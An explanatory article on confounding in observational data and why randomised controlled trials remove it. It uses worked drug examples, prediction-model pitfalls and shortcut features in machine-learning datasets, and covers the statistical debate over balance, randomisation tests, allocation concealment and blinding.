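# Confounding in Observational Data: What Randomised Trials Guarantee and Reused Machine-Learning Datasets Do Not

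## What a confounder is and how it misleads

Confounding distorts an estimate of an effect when the groups being compared already differed in ways that influence the result. For example, patients who take a drug may be sicker than patients who do not, so a raw comparison of their death rates reflects the effects of both the illness and the drug. Statisticians call the variable responsible, here the severity of the illness, a confounder.

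The best-known defence against confounding is the randomised controlled trial, which randomly assigns people to the drug or the comparison group. Most data do not come from trials. Hospitals keep records for treatment and billing, governments run surveys, websites log clicks, and researchers later use the results to answer questions the data were not collected for. Machine-learning researchers do this on a large scale, training and testing models on images, texts or patient records that other people assembled. Anyone who relies on such data has to ask how the records came to be in the groups being compared.

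The treatment is the thing whose effect is in question, such as a drug, a training programme or a software feature, and the outcome is the result it may change. Each person has two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without it, and the difference between them is the treatment's effect on that person. *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020) gives the example of an imaginary patient, Zeus, who dies five days after a heart transplant and would have been alive without it, so the transplant caused his death. In practice nobody could know this, because Zeus either has the transplant or does not, and the other outcome never happens. However large a dataset grows, "it will always be too small by half", in the words of the textbook chapter *Potential Outcomes and Randomization*, because it can include only one of each person's two potential outcomes.

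Researchers therefore settle for the average effect, which is the mean difference between the two potential outcomes over a stated group. In the invented family of twenty to which Zeus belongs, ten would die if everyone had a transplant and ten if nobody did, so the average effect is zero, even though the operation would kill six members and save another six. An effect is also always a contrast between two specific courses of action. "The effect of aspirin" is vague until someone specifies, say, 150 mg a day for five years against no aspirin.

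Observational data are records of what happened when nobody assigned the treatment for a study. *From Controlled to Undisciplined Data* (Dominici, Bargagli-Stoffi and Mealli, 2021) points out that people often collect such data for other purposes, and that researchers who use the data later have no control over who got the treatment.

### A helpful drug that looks harmful

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with the same disease, 500 have mild cases and 500 have severe ones. Without treatment, 10% of the mild cases and 40% of the severe cases die. A drug lowers each of those risks by 5 percentage points, to 5% and 35%. If all 1,000 patients took it, 200 would die, compared with 250 if none did. Its average effect is to lower the risk of death from 25% to 20%.

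Doctors give the drug mainly to the patients who worry them most, treating 400 of the 500 severe cases but only 100 of the 500 mild ones.

| | Treated patients | Deaths among them | Untreated patients | Deaths among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| Severe | 400 | 140 (35%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| All | 500 | 145 (29%) | 500 | 80 (16%) |

An analyst who has only the bottom row finds that 29% of the treated patients died, against 16% of the untreated, so the drug seems to kill thirteen patients in every hundred. In both rows above it, the death rate is 5 percentage points lower among the treated. The bottom row is misleading because four-fifths of the treated patients are severe cases and four-fifths of the untreated are mild, and severity raises the risk of death by 30 points, six times as much as the drug lowers it.

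Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Dominici and colleagues construct another example, in which 83% of people who adopted a dog had severe symptoms of depression a year later, compared with 78% of people who did not. Yet the dog owners did better both among people who started out severely depressed and among those who started out mildly depressed. The overall comparison reverses because about three-quarters of those who started out severely depressed had adopted a dog, compared with fewer than a quarter of those who started out mildly depressed.

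Epidemiologists speak of confounding by indication when the confounding comes from doctors treating the patients who most need it, as with the drug. In Hernán and Robins's example, aspirin halves five-year mortality, but doctors prescribe it mainly to people at high risk of a cardiovascular death, so those who take it die at one and a half times the rate of those who do not. They remark that a physician who reads the raw figures and withholds aspirin "will be sued for malpractice".

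The direction of the error depends entirely on who gets the treatment. Keep the 1,000 patients and the drug exactly as they are, let doctors treat 500 people in each case, and change only their habits:

| Whom doctors treat | Deaths, treated | Deaths, untreated | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mild, 400 severe | 29% | 16% | 13 points worse |
| 208 mild, 292 severe | 22.5% | 22.5% | none |
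| 250 mild, 250 severe | 20% | 25% | 5 points better |
| 400 mild, 100 severe | 11% | 34% | 23 points better |

Only the third row gives the right answer, because there the two groups contain the same mix of patients. The second row deserves as much suspicion as the first, because a moderate preference for giving the drug to severe cases exactly cancels its benefit, and an analyst would report that the drug does nothing. The last row could describe an expensive new drug that goes mostly to patients who were healthier to begin with. Dominici and colleagues raise this worry about income, since richer people may have easier access to a new medicine and also be in better health.

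### Where the 13 points come from

A short piece of algebra splits any such comparison into the part that the treatment caused and the part that it did not. Write Y₁ for the outcome a person would have with the treatment and Y₀ for the outcome without it, and let E[ · | group] stand for the average over a group. The analyst sees Y₁ for the treated and Y₀ for the untreated, so the observed difference is

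E[Y₁ | treated] − E[Y₀ | untreated].

Now subtract and add back one more quantity, E[Y₀ | treated], which is the average outcome the treated would have had without treatment. The total stays the same, and the terms regroup:

observed difference = (E[Y₁ | treated] − E[Y₀ | treated]) + (E[Y₀ | treated] − E[Y₀ | untreated]).

The first bracket is the effect of the treatment on the people who got it. The second is the difference the two groups would have shown if nobody had received the treatment. In the example, the treated group would have lost 10 of its 100 mild cases and 160 of its 400 severe ones without the drug, or 34% of its 500 patients. So 29 − 16 = (29 − 34) + (34 − 16), or 13 = −5 + 18. The drug lowers the treated group's death rate by 5 percentage points, but the doctors' choice of patients adds 18 points to the difference between the groups.

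The 34% is not in the hospital's records because it is the death rate the treated patients would have had without the drug. An analyst has to get that figure, or an equivalent, from elsewhere, and methods differ mainly in the source they use. A trial assigns patients to groups at random, which makes the second bracket zero on average. Adjustment tries to estimate the missing figure from untreated patients who resemble the treated ones.

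*The Experimental Ideal*, a textbook chapter that sets out the same identity, applies it to the 2005 National Health Interview Survey in the United States. The survey asked people to rate their health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor) and whether they had spent a night in hospital in the past year. The average rating was 2.79 among the 7,774 people who had stayed in hospital and 2.07 among the 90,049 who had not. The hospital group therefore reported worse health, by 0.71 points before rounding. Hospitals could have caused some of this gap, through infections for example, but people who go to hospital were mostly less healthy before they went. The chapter calls the second bracket "selection bias", the usual term in economics. Epidemiologists such as Hernán and Robins use that term for a different problem, so a reader who moves between the two fields has to check which one an author means.

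The first bracket, the effect on the treated, can be far from the average effect. In the drug example both are 5 points, since the drug helps everyone equally. *Potential Outcomes and Randomization* gives an example where they differ. Ten patients have COVID-19, and a perfect doctor, who knows both potential outcomes for each of them, ventilates only the five who will live longer that way. Those five gain an average of 4.4 years each. The other five would have lost an average of 3.2 years each, so the average effect over all ten is a gain of 0.6. The ventilated patients live 7.0 years on average and the others 7.4. The observed difference of −0.4 is the 4.4 years gained by the treated plus a gap of −4.8 years that would have existed between the groups without ventilators. The raw comparison makes ventilators look harmful even though every patient received the best possible care.

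A larger dataset makes a confounded estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the true effect. A 95% interval is a range built so that in about 95 of 100 repeated samples it would contain the figure that an unlimited sample would give. With 500 patients in each group, the interval for the drug runs from about 8 to 18 points of apparent harm. With 50,000 in each group, it runs from about 12.5 to 13.5. The interval narrows around 13, but the true effect is −5. In the hospital survey, with nearly 98,000 respondents, the gap is 58.9 standard errors from zero, which rules out chance as an explanation but not the prior ill health of hospital patients.

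### Which variables count

A confounder is a cause of both the treatment and the outcome. Severity confounds the drug comparison because it affects both what doctors prescribe and whether patients die. Hernán and Robins give everyday examples. Physically fit people are more likely to become firefighters and more likely to live long, so the job looks safer than it is. An undiagnosed illness can stop a person from exercising and later kill them, so exercise looks more protective than it is.

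Older textbooks defined a confounder more loosely, as any variable that is associated with the treatment, is associated with the outcome among people who had the same treatment, and is not a step on the path from treatment to outcome. In *On the definition of a confounder*, VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) reject this definition because some variables meet all three conditions, yet comparing people who are alike on them introduces bias. Hernán and Robins give an example in which exercise has no effect on cervical cancer. Health-conscious women exercise more and get more screening tests, and a pre-cancerous lesion also makes a test more likely. Testing is therefore associated with both exercise and cancer, though it causes neither. The raw comparison of active and inactive women is sound, since nothing causes both exercise and cancer. But among women who had a test, those who are less health-conscious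 are more likely to have been tested because of a lesion. Within that group, inactive women have more cancer, and exercise seems to protect against it.

Adjusting for a consequence of the treatment can also mislead. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) describes the "birthweight paradox", in which low-birthweight babies die less often if their mothers smoked during pregnancy. Smoking lowers birthweight. A small baby whose mother did not smoke must be small for some other reason, and that reason may well be deadlier. An analyst who compares only babies of equal weight could therefore conclude that smoking protects the small ones.

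VanderWeele and Shpitser checked six candidate definitions of a confounder for two properties. Controlling for all the confounders should remove the confounding, and controlling for each one should help to remove or reduce bias in at least some analysis. Only one definition had both properties. It concerns sets of variables, all settled before treatment, such that among people alike on all of them the treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes. If dropping any variable from such a set would break this condition, every variable in the set is a confounder. In the drug example, the set contains only severity. The definition also includes variables that stand in for a common cause. If hardened arteries cause both heart disease and stroke, and doctors prescribe aspirin for heart disease, then adjusting for the heart disease diagnosis can remove the confounding even when nobody has measured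 the arteries.

All of these definitions depend on what causes what, and that knowledge has to come from outside the data. The table of treatments and deaths would look the same whether the doctors chose treatments based on severity alone or on other factors too. VanderWeele and Shpitser note that without further experiments or strong assumptions, there is mostly no way to test whether a variable is a confounder.

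### Predicting deaths and preventing them

Records that are good enough to predict an outcome can still mislead about a treatment's effect. Suppose a hospital trains a model on the 1,000 patients, with drug use as the only input. The model will predict a 29% risk of death for treated patients and 16% for untreated ones. If doctors prescribe the same way next year, those predictions will be about right, and an insurer could plan on them. But a doctor who concludes from them that the drug is harmful, and takes a severe case off it, raises that patient's risk from 35% to 40%.

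People can misread real prediction models in this way. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) examines PREDICT, a model of five-year cardiovascular risk built from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a woman who smokes, has a systolic blood pressure of 120 and takes medication to lower it, the model predicts a risk of 11%. Changing only the medication entry to "no" lowers the predicted risk to 8%. The most likely explanation is that past episodes of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out, led doctors to prescribe the drugs and also damaged the patients' hearts. The 3-point difference is therefore not a reason to stop the medication.

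Training a model only on untreated patients does not remove the confounding. In the drug example, such a model would estimate the risk of death without the drug at 16%, when 25% of all patients would die if nobody took it. Ignoring treatment altogether does not solve the problem either. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a model built to find pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. It assigned low risks to patients with asthma, who had died less often because hospitals had been giving them intensive care. Sending them home because of their low predicted risk would have withdrawn the care that had kept their death rate low.

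If the model of the 1,000 patients had also used severity, its predictions for the severe cases would have been 35% against 40%, and reading them as advice would have been safe because severity is the only confounder in the example. Developers usually choose a model's inputs for accuracy, and van Geloven and colleagues would expect inputs chosen that way to remove confounding only in special cases. Learning algorithms are also tuned to make prediction error small, and *Orthogonal prediction of counterfactual outcomes* reports that this does not guarantee an accurate estimate of an effect.

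Predictions can be checked against data in a way that causal estimates from observational data cannot, which probably explains much of machine learning's success with prediction. Hernán and colleagues observe that prediction needs only a large dataset of inputs and outputs, an algorithm that maps one to the other, and a measure of how well the mapping does. With these, a computer can improve the mapping with no knowledge of causes. When we estimate an effect from observational data, we lack the third. More hospital records would give the same 29% and 16%, but none would contain the 34% that shows what the drug did. A prior hospital stay, to take their example, is a very useful predictor of death among heart patients, but closing hospital wards would not save lives.

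### Datasets, and another use of the word

A machine-learning dataset is a collection of examples, each with features and usually a label. The features are the model's input, such as the pixels of an X-ray or a patient's age and blood pressure. The label is the output it should produce, such as "pneumonia" or "died". In training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels on one portion of the examples. In testing, researchers run the model on examples they held back and count how often it is right. Both portions usually come from the same dataset, split at random.

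People who work with such datasets often use "confounder" in a different sense. Sinha and Raamana (2025), in *Indiscriminate adjustment for confounders is worse than you think*, describe confounding variables in observational datasets that bias predictive models. *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* gives a typical description of the problem, in which a model's predictions follow the confounder and not the information about the target. This sense requires neither a treatment nor an effect to estimate. Often the confounder is a feature that correlates with the label only because of how the data were collected, such as a mark left by one hospital's scanner in a collection where that hospital supplied most of the sick patients. Such a feature is better called a shortcut.

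Severity would confound the drug comparison even if the hospital had perfect records of every patient in the country, but knowing severity helps a model that only has to predict deaths. The scanner mark helps the model only on images from that one collection.

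## Assigning the treatment by chance

In the drug example, the doctors added 18 points to the gap in death rates by choosing sicker patients for treatment. A randomised controlled trial replaces their choice with a coin toss, a shuffled list or a computer's random numbers, none of which depends on how ill a patient is.

### Why chance removes confounding

The doctors' choices were related to Y₀, a patient's outcome without the drug, because they mainly picked the patients most likely to die. A coin toss is unrelated to Y₀ and to Y₁, the outcome with the drug. Statisticians say that the assignment is independent of Y₁ and Y₀, and it follows that the two groups have the same expected outcome without the drug:

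E[Y₀ | treated] = E[Y₀ | untreated] = E[Y₀].

The part of the observed difference that came from the choice of patients, E[Y₀ | treated] − E[Y₀ | untreated], is therefore zero on average. The rest is the drug's effect on the people who got it. Since chance picked those people, the effect on them is on average the effect on everyone, E[Y₁] − E[Y₀]. The potential outcomes, which are settled before the coin toss, are independent of the assignment, but the observed outcomes still depend on it if the drug has any effect.

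This argument does not depend on severity. Even an undiscovered gene can affect a patient's chances only through Y₀ and Y₁, and the coin toss is independent of both. Unlike adjustment, randomisation therefore does not require a record of each confounder.

In *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018), the economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright write each person's outcome as the treatment's effect on that person plus the contributions of all other causes. The difference between the group means is then the average effect among the treated plus S₁ − S₀, where S₁ and S₀ are the average contributions of the other causes in the treated and untreated groups. Random assignment makes S₁ − S₀ zero on average over imagined repetitions of the draw with the same people, whether or not anyone has observed the causes. Deaton and Cartwright think people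 trust trials too much, but they accept this theorem and call it "remarkable" because it requires so few assumptions.

The theorem works only for averages, because the difference between two means is also the mean of the individual differences. This is not true of medians or of the number of people a treatment harms. In Zeus's family, where a transplant would kill six people and save six others, a trial would on average find no difference in deaths and could not reveal the twelve people whose survival depended on the transplant.

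In a trial of the same 1,000 patients, a computer picks 500 at random to receive the drug. On average, each group contains 250 mild and 250 severe cases. The expected number of deaths is 100 among the treated and 125 among the untreated, or 20% against 25%. An analyst can therefore get the right answer from the totals without accounting for severity.

A single trial will not hit those figures exactly. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between an estimate and the truth over repeated trials, is

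√(0.20 × 0.80/500 + 0.25 × 0.75/500) = 0.026,

or 2.6 points. About 95 trials in 100 would give an estimate within 5.2 points of the true effect, so anywhere from 10 points fewer deaths to a fraction of a point more. About three trials in 100 would make the drug look harmful. An error of 18 points, which the doctors' choices produced, would be nearly seven standard errors and practically never happens by chance. More patients also help here, as they did not with the hospital's records. With 50,000 in each group, the estimate would settle on the true 5 points of benefit, with a standard error of about a quarter of a point.

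### Fisher's randomisation test

Random assignment also lets an analyst calculate how likely chance alone was to produce a result. Suppose a trial has eight patients, and a random draw gives the drug to four of them. Those four survive and the other four die. If the drug had no effect on anyone, the same four people would have survived in either group, and the draw happened to give the drug to all of them. There are 8!/(4! × 4!) = 70 ways to choose four people from eight, and the draw made each equally likely. The table sorts all 70 by the result they would have produced.

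| Survivors among the four treated | Possible draws |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 16 |
| 2 | 36 |
| 1 | 16 |
| 0 | 1 |

Only one draw in 70 gives a result this favourable to the drug, a probability of 1.4%. If three of the treated and one of the untreated had survived, 17 draws in 70 would have given a result at least as favourable, a probability of 24%, and the trial would be weak evidence.

Ronald Fisher, the British statistician who devised the test, explained it with eight cups of tea and a woman who had to say whether the milk went in first or last. Four cups were of each kind, in random order, so a guesser had one chance in 70 of getting them all right. The Bayesian statistician Dennis Lindley later objected that a haphazard order would do, without physical randomisation. The statistician Stephen Senn disagrees. In *Seven myths of randomisation in clinical trials*, Senn (2012) points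 out that the figure of 1 in 70 holds only if every order is equally likely, and a person arranging cups haphazardly will favour some orders over others. Fisher had made the same point about telepathy experiments. If thousands of radio listeners try to guess a card and the chosen card is the queen of diamonds, more than one in 52 will get it right, because people name red cards more often than black ones.

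In larger trials, a computer shuffles the treatment labels thousands of times and counts how often a shuffle gives a difference as large as the real one. The patients need not be a random sample of any wider population, because the method relies only on the random draw that assigned the treatments. *Randomization-Based Nonparanormal Adjusted Marginal Inference* (2026) extends the method to analyses that also use patients' recorded characteristics, and found that shuffling and a standard formula gave closely matching probabilities in 20 historical trials with large samples. In small trials, the number of possible draws limits how small the probability can be. Ten patients in two equal groups allow only 252 draws, so Senn (2026), in *Randomisation in Clinical Trials*, treats any two-sided probability below 2/252, or about 0.8%, as suspect.

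The test addresses only the hypothesis that the treatment has no effect on anybody. This is stricter than the hypothesis that the average effect is zero. The transplants in Zeus's family satisfy the second hypothesis.

Fisher developed the theory of randomisation for farming experiments at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England, where experimenters compared crops on plots of unequal fertility. In a note on *The arrangement of field experiments* (Fisher, 1926), he recalled that the work had two aims, making experiments more precise and getting a valid estimate of their error, and that experimenters had somewhat confused the two. Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow had already used randomisation in an 1884 study of human sensation, but Senn credits Fisher with the first theory of why it works.

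The landmark randomised trial in medicine is the Medical Research Council's trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis, published in 1948. Austin Bradford Hill, who helped design it, valued random assignment because it stopped doctors from selecting patients for treatment by perceived need, which would cause confounding by indication. In 1990 he recalled deliberately avoiding the word "randomization" at the time, because he was trying to persuade doctors to join and "might have scared them off".

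### Chance imbalance and blocking

On average, half of each group in the drug trial will be severe cases, but in any one draw the share will probably not be exactly half. The two groups' shares will typically differ by about 3 points, say 51.5% against 48.5%. Since severity raises the risk of death by 30 points, a 3-point difference in severe cases shifts the estimated effect by about 1 point. A difference of 10 points or more, enough to shift the estimate by 3 points, occurs in about one draw in 500.

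The standard error of 2.6 already includes this shift. Independent errors add as squares, and here the two parts are the 0.95 points that come from the uneven split of severe cases and the 2.46 points that come from everything else that decides who lives:

0.95² + 2.46² = 2.64².

The formula accounts for severity even if nobody knows about it, because it uses the spread of outcomes within each group. Severity contributes to that spread, since each group contains both mild and severe cases.

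A smaller trial has larger imbalances and a correspondingly larger standard error. With only 40 of these patients, 20 in each group, the share of severe cases would typically differ by 16 points, which would shift the estimate by nearly 5, but the standard error would be 13. The shift is a little over a third of the standard error in both trials. Senn therefore calls it a myth that large trials are more trustworthy because they are better balanced. The narrower interval already reflects the better balance, so an analyst who also cites balance as a separate reason for confidence counts it twice.

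If the researchers record severity before assigning treatment, they can use blocking to remove the error it causes. They shuffle the mild and severe cases separately and give the drug to half of each, so that both groups contain 250 severe cases. This lowers the standard error from 2.6 to 2.5 points, which an unblocked trial would need about 150 more patients to match. Blocking reduces the error more when the blocking variable explains more of the variation in the outcome.

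The analysis of a trial has to match its design. Senn illustrates this with a trial in which 29 patients with enuresis (bed-wetting) spent 14 days on a drug and 14 on a placebo, so that each served as their own comparison. Patients had an average of 2.17 more dry nights on the drug. An analysis that pairs each patient's two periods gives a 95% interval from 0.91 to 3.43 nights and a one-sided p-value of 0.00074. If the analyst instead treats the results as coming from two separate groups, the estimate stays at 2.17, but the p-value rises to 0.0141 and the interval widens to between 0.24 and 4.10, because it allows for differences between patients that the design had already removed.

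Researchers who did not block on severity but recorded it can still compare treated and untreated patients within the mild cases and within the severe ones, then combine the two results. This recovers nearly all of the gain from blocking. Senn thinks they are obliged to do this, and explains why with a game of two dice, one red and one black. Before the roll, the chance that the total is ten is 1 in 12. A player who has seen the red die land on two knows that ten is impossible and should no longer quote 1 in 12. A cause that nobody has recorded is like a red die the player has not seen, so the odds over all possible rolls are still the right ones to use.

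Many trial reports run significance tests on patients' characteristics at the start to look for imbalances between the groups. Deaton and Cartwright object that if the treatment was properly randomised, any difference is due to chance by definition, so a significant result can only be a false positive. They would look at how large the difference is and how much the characteristic matters to the outcome, so a 3-point imbalance in disease severity deserves more attention than a 10-point imbalance in shoe size.

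Another remedy is rerandomisation, in which researchers discard draws that miss a preset standard of balance and draw again until one meets it. It suits studies that assign villages or clinics all at once, but most drug trials cannot use it because patients enrol one at a time. Senn observes that a list may assign treatment B to the 89th patient long before anyone knows who that patient will be. Some statisticians have proposed choosing the best-balanced allocation outright. *Does Rerandomization Help Beyond Covariate Adjustment* (2025) warns that such designs can leave unmeasured variables unbalanced and may invalidate the usual error calculations, which rely on a known chance procedure.

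### The dispute over balance

People often claim more for trials than the theorem supports. A manual from the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank states that a randomised evaluation gives the true impact of a programme because "we have eliminated all observed and unobserved factors" that might otherwise explain the result. Deaton and Cartwright call this false because it confuses balance in one trial with balance on average over many imaginary ones. If the manual were right, the drug trial would give exactly 5 points every time, and there would be no need for a standard error. In *Reflections on RCTs*, a later reply to their critics, Deaton and Cartwright (2018) describe an archer whose shots are unbiased but never hit the target, because half land two feet to the left and half two feet to the right.

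They also argue that a single hidden cause could ruin a trial. The human genome has three billion base pairs, the units of the genetic code. Perhaps only one of them affects the outcome, and if chance distributes it unevenly between the groups, the result may be far from the truth.

Senn, in *Being a statistician means never having to say you are certain*, rejects this argument because those who make it suppose that a rare event has happened and then complain that it is not rare. He compares it to saying that six sixes in a row are not unusual, since after five sixes the chance of another is one in six. In his view, a trial needs a valid statement of how large the error could be rather than balanced groups, and randomisation is not meant to provide balance. The ordinary analysis assumes that the groups will be unbalanced and allows for this, so it would be wrong if they were balanced, as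 the bed-wetting trial showed.

An extreme version of the drug example can test the base-pair argument. Suppose that the drug does nothing and that a single undiscovered gene kills the quarter of patients who carry it, while the rest survive. Any difference in death rates must then come from an uneven split of the gene. With 500 patients in each group, the share of carriers will typically differ by 2.7 percentage points. An analyst who knows only the number of deaths in each group will calculate a standard error of 2.7 points. The standard error correctly allows for the unknown gene because a cause that can make the groups differ also makes patients differ within each group. An unlucky split will still mislead the analyst, but no more often than the confidence interval implies.

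The philosopher John Worrall made a related objection in 2002. He argued that since there are indefinitely many possible confounders, the chance that at least one is unbalanced might well be high. That is true but harmless, because only the combined influence of all the causes can move the result, and in the example above that influence is no larger than the standard error suggests. In *Randomized experiments and causal inference*, Maziarz proposes saying that randomisation balances this total influence "in the statistical sense", meaning that large imbalances are unlikely and researchers can calculate how unlikely. He compares a trial to a test of a coin. Four tosses of a fair coin give exactly two heads in only 6 of the 16 possible outcomes, but tossing a coin is still a way to find out whether it is fair.

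The two sides disagree less on this point than their tone suggests. Deaton and Cartwright agree that only the net effect of the other causes matters and that imbalance does not invalidate the standard error. In their reply, they call the ability to generate standard errors "the true role of randomization". Both their criticism of the manual and Senn's answer about the base pairs remain valid.

They also object that randomising ignores what people already know. William Gosset, who ran experiments for the Guinness brewery, never accepted Fisher's case for randomising and argued that his own planned layouts gave more precise results. Deaton and Cartwright think he was right about precision, and that Fisher won because randomisation gave a sound basis for judging error. Blocking answers most of this objection. Senn sums up Fisher's advice as "block what you can and randomise what you can't",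 and reports that a randomised trial is expected to need about one more patient than a perfectly balanced design for each characteristic in the analysis.

Some objections to randomised trials are ethical. ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood of newborns whose lungs are failing, cut mortality from 80% to 20% in its inventors' early work. They then ran a trial that assigned more babies to whichever treatment was succeeding. One baby received conventional care and died, and eleven received ECMO and lived. Researchers still thought a standard trial was necessary, and in it four of ten babies on conventional care died, against none of nine on ECMO. The early figures did not come from random assignment, so the babies given ECMO could have differed from those treated before, but only a very large difference could explain a fall from 80% to 20%. A case like this is a reason not to randomise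 when the answer is already fairly clear, but not a reason to doubt what a trial finds.

### Two simulations

If trials depend on a valid statement of error, we need to know whether the usual statements are valid. Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of a false positive, a test result that indicates an effect when there is none. Deaton and Cartwright simulated trials to see whether the usual t-test, which divides the difference in means by its standard error, produces false positives at that rate.

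One simulation used an invented treatment that affects everyone but has an average effect of exactly zero over a large population. About seven people in ten lose a little by it and a few gain a great deal, as might happen with small business loans. Without treatment, everybody scores zero. The simulation drew 100 samples of 50 people and randomly split each sample into two groups of 25, repeating the split 1,000 times. A t-test found a statistically significant effect in 13.5% of these trials. With 500 people in each group, this fell to 6.1%.

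Senn did not believe this, because statisticians had known since the 1930s that the t-test works well on data that are not normally distributed when the treatment has no effect. He simulated 100 samples of 50 values from the same kind of skewed distribution and split each sample at random 2,000 times. The false-positive rate averaged about 4% and reached nearly 6% in the worst samples.

In Senn's simulation, the lopsided numbers are patients' outcomes, and each patient's outcome is the same in either group, so the treatment has no effect on anyone. In Deaton and Cartwright's, the numbers are the effects of the treatment, so a person's score changes from zero to something else when he or she gets it. Senn argues that their hypothesis of a zero average effect holds only for an imaginary population and almost never for the people in the trial. When the test reports an effect in one of their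 samples, the treatment usually did have an average effect on that sample.

That explains some but not all of the 13.5%. Deaton and Cartwright show one sample of 100 people in which a single person would gain 48.3 and the other 99 would lose 0.51 on average, so the average effect is almost zero. In half of all random assignments, that person is in the untreated group and the gain is not observed. The treated group then consists mostly of people with small losses, the scatter is low, and the test sometimes gives a statistically significant negative result. When that person is in the treated group, the scatter is so large that the test rarely gives a significant result. Shuffling the treatment labels, as in Fisher's test, does not solve the problem, because that tests the hypothesis that the treatment affects nobody, which is false here.

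How much this matters depends on whether such treatments exist. Senn finds it hard to believe that a treatment could have large effects on individuals that cancel out to nothing, and he challenges anyone to find one. The statistician Andrew Gelman disagreed in a reply beneath Senn's post, saying it had never made sense to him to assume that a treatment affects everyone equally. The issue is minor for most drug trials. Death is a yes-or-no outcome, so a value like 48.3 cannot occur, and 500 patients per group is enough for the usual formula. The issue is more serious for trials that measure money, where a few people can account for most of the total and policymakers need to know whether the average gain exceeds the cost.

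Evidence from published trials suggests that the error statements are sometimes wrong. Deaton and Cartwright cite the economist Alwyn Young's reanalysis of 2,027 regressions from 53 papers on randomised trials in economics. Using Fisher's approach, Young could not reject the hypothesis that the treatment affected no one for 30% to 40% of the individual estimates that the papers had reported as significant. The fault lay in the formulas applied after the randomisation, and Young could check them only because the treatments had been randomised.

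Guido Imbens, an economist at Stanford, is less worried. His *Better LATE Than Nothing* (2009) replied to an earlier paper in which Deaton criticised what he saw as an excessive use of experimental methods in economics. In *Comments On* (2018), his response to Deaton and Cartwright's paper, Imbens credits the spread of experiments with making economists far more careful about establishing causes than they were before the mid-1980s, and he would be disappointed if the criticism reversed that.

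Gelman skipped the argument over balance because he does not find average effects very useful. He agrees with Deaton and Cartwright that people overrate trials, and complains that once a study has random assignment, researchers "often seem to turn off their brains" about everything else, including whom the result applies to. But he does not blame the randomisation itself, and adds that all of Deaton and Cartwright's criticisms also apply to non-randomised studies, where researchers are just more cautious about their findings.

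## Controls, blinding and follow-up

Random assignment makes the groups in a trial comparable only at the start. After that, staff may care for one group differently, and some participants will be lost before anyone measures their outcomes. In their reply to critics, Deaton and Cartwright adopt the term "post-randomization experiences" for such events and complain that researchers rarely show that their own trials were free of them.

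### What the comparison group receives

The choice of comparison group decides which effect a trial measures. If the comparison group gets nothing, the difference between the groups combines the drug's chemical action with the effects of the extra attention that treated patients receive and their belief that they will improve. A placebo, such as a pill with no active ingredient, gives both groups the same attention and belief, so the difference reflects only the chemical action. A health service deciding whether to pay for the drug may prefer a comparison with usual care, because it wants to know how much patients would gain over their current treatment. A doctor who can already prescribe an effective drug wants a comparison with that drug. If the two drugs give similar results, such a trial cannot show that either works, because two ineffective drugs would also give similar results.

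Comparison groups do not always receive what the researchers planned. *To use financial incentives or not?*, an analysis of four sanitation experiments, reports that the programme also reached 25% of the comparison group in India and 14% in Indonesia. Deaton and Cartwright's original paper mentions an anti-poverty programme of livestock, training and support that did well in five of six countries. A South Indian trial did not show the same result, and its comparison group had access to much the same benefits. Researchers can detect this only by recording what the comparison group received.

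### Concealing the next assignment

Whoever enrols patients must not know which group the next one will join. Suppose a recruiter for the drug trial, where each group should contain 250 mild and 250 severe cases, has seen the allocation list and hopes the drug will succeed. He turns away a fifth of the severe patients who would have joined the drug group. The remaining 450 have a death rate of 18.3%, against 25% in the comparison group, so the drug seems to save 6.7 patients in every hundred when it really saves 5. If he instead turned away a fifth of the severe patients due to join the comparison group, because he didn't want them to go without the drug, the apparent benefit would fall to 3.3 patients in every hundred.

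This leaves a difference between the groups at the start, but a reader could easily miss it. Severe cases make up 44% of the smaller group and 50% of the other, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one trial in eleven. Researchers therefore look for the bias across many trials. They take meta-analyses, which pool trials of the same question, and compare the well-concealed trials in each with the rest.

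These comparisons use odds, the number of people who die divided by the number who survive. A 20% death rate is odds of 0.25 and a 25% rate is odds of 0.33, so the drug has an odds ratio of 0.75. Dividing the odds ratio from poorly concealed trials by the one from well-concealed trials gives a ratio of odds ratios. A ratio below 1 means the poorly concealed trials reported larger benefits. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) combined seven studies and obtained 0.90, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 0.97. A bias of that size would raise the drug's apparent benefit from 5 percentage points to 6.6, about what the hopeful recruiter achieved. A later survey, *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials* (Wang, Parpia and colleagues, 2024), gives 0.92.

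The problem does not appear in every field. In 46 meta-analyses of nutrition trials, *Empirical evidence of study design biases in nutrition randomised controlled trials* found a ratio of 1.00 (0.96 to 1.04), calculated from risks instead of odds. Among 198 physical therapy trials, *What is the influence of randomisation sequence generation and allocation concealment* found somewhat larger effects where concealment was poor, but chance could explain the difference. Reviewers often count a trial as poorly concealed when its report leaves the method unclear. Some of those trials probably concealed the list properly, which would pull the measured difference towards zero.

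### Blinding

Blinding means that, once a trial has begun, people don't know who got which treatment. Patients who know they received the real drug may report less pain because they expect to feel better. Carers who know may give extra help to patients who didn't receive it, and assessors who know may mark an ambiguous scan in favour of the treatment they believe in. Senn points out that convincing blinding depends on randomisation.

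Estimates of how much blinding matters vary widely. Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, compared blinded and unblinded trials among 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses and found no average difference in estimated treatment effects. The ratio of odds ratios was 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) for assessors judging subjective outcomes and 0.91 (0.61 to 1.34) for patients reporting their own symptoms. Wang and colleagues' survey gives 0.69 for assessors of subjective outcomes and 0.36 for patients' own reports, which would be a very large exaggeration of the treatment effect.

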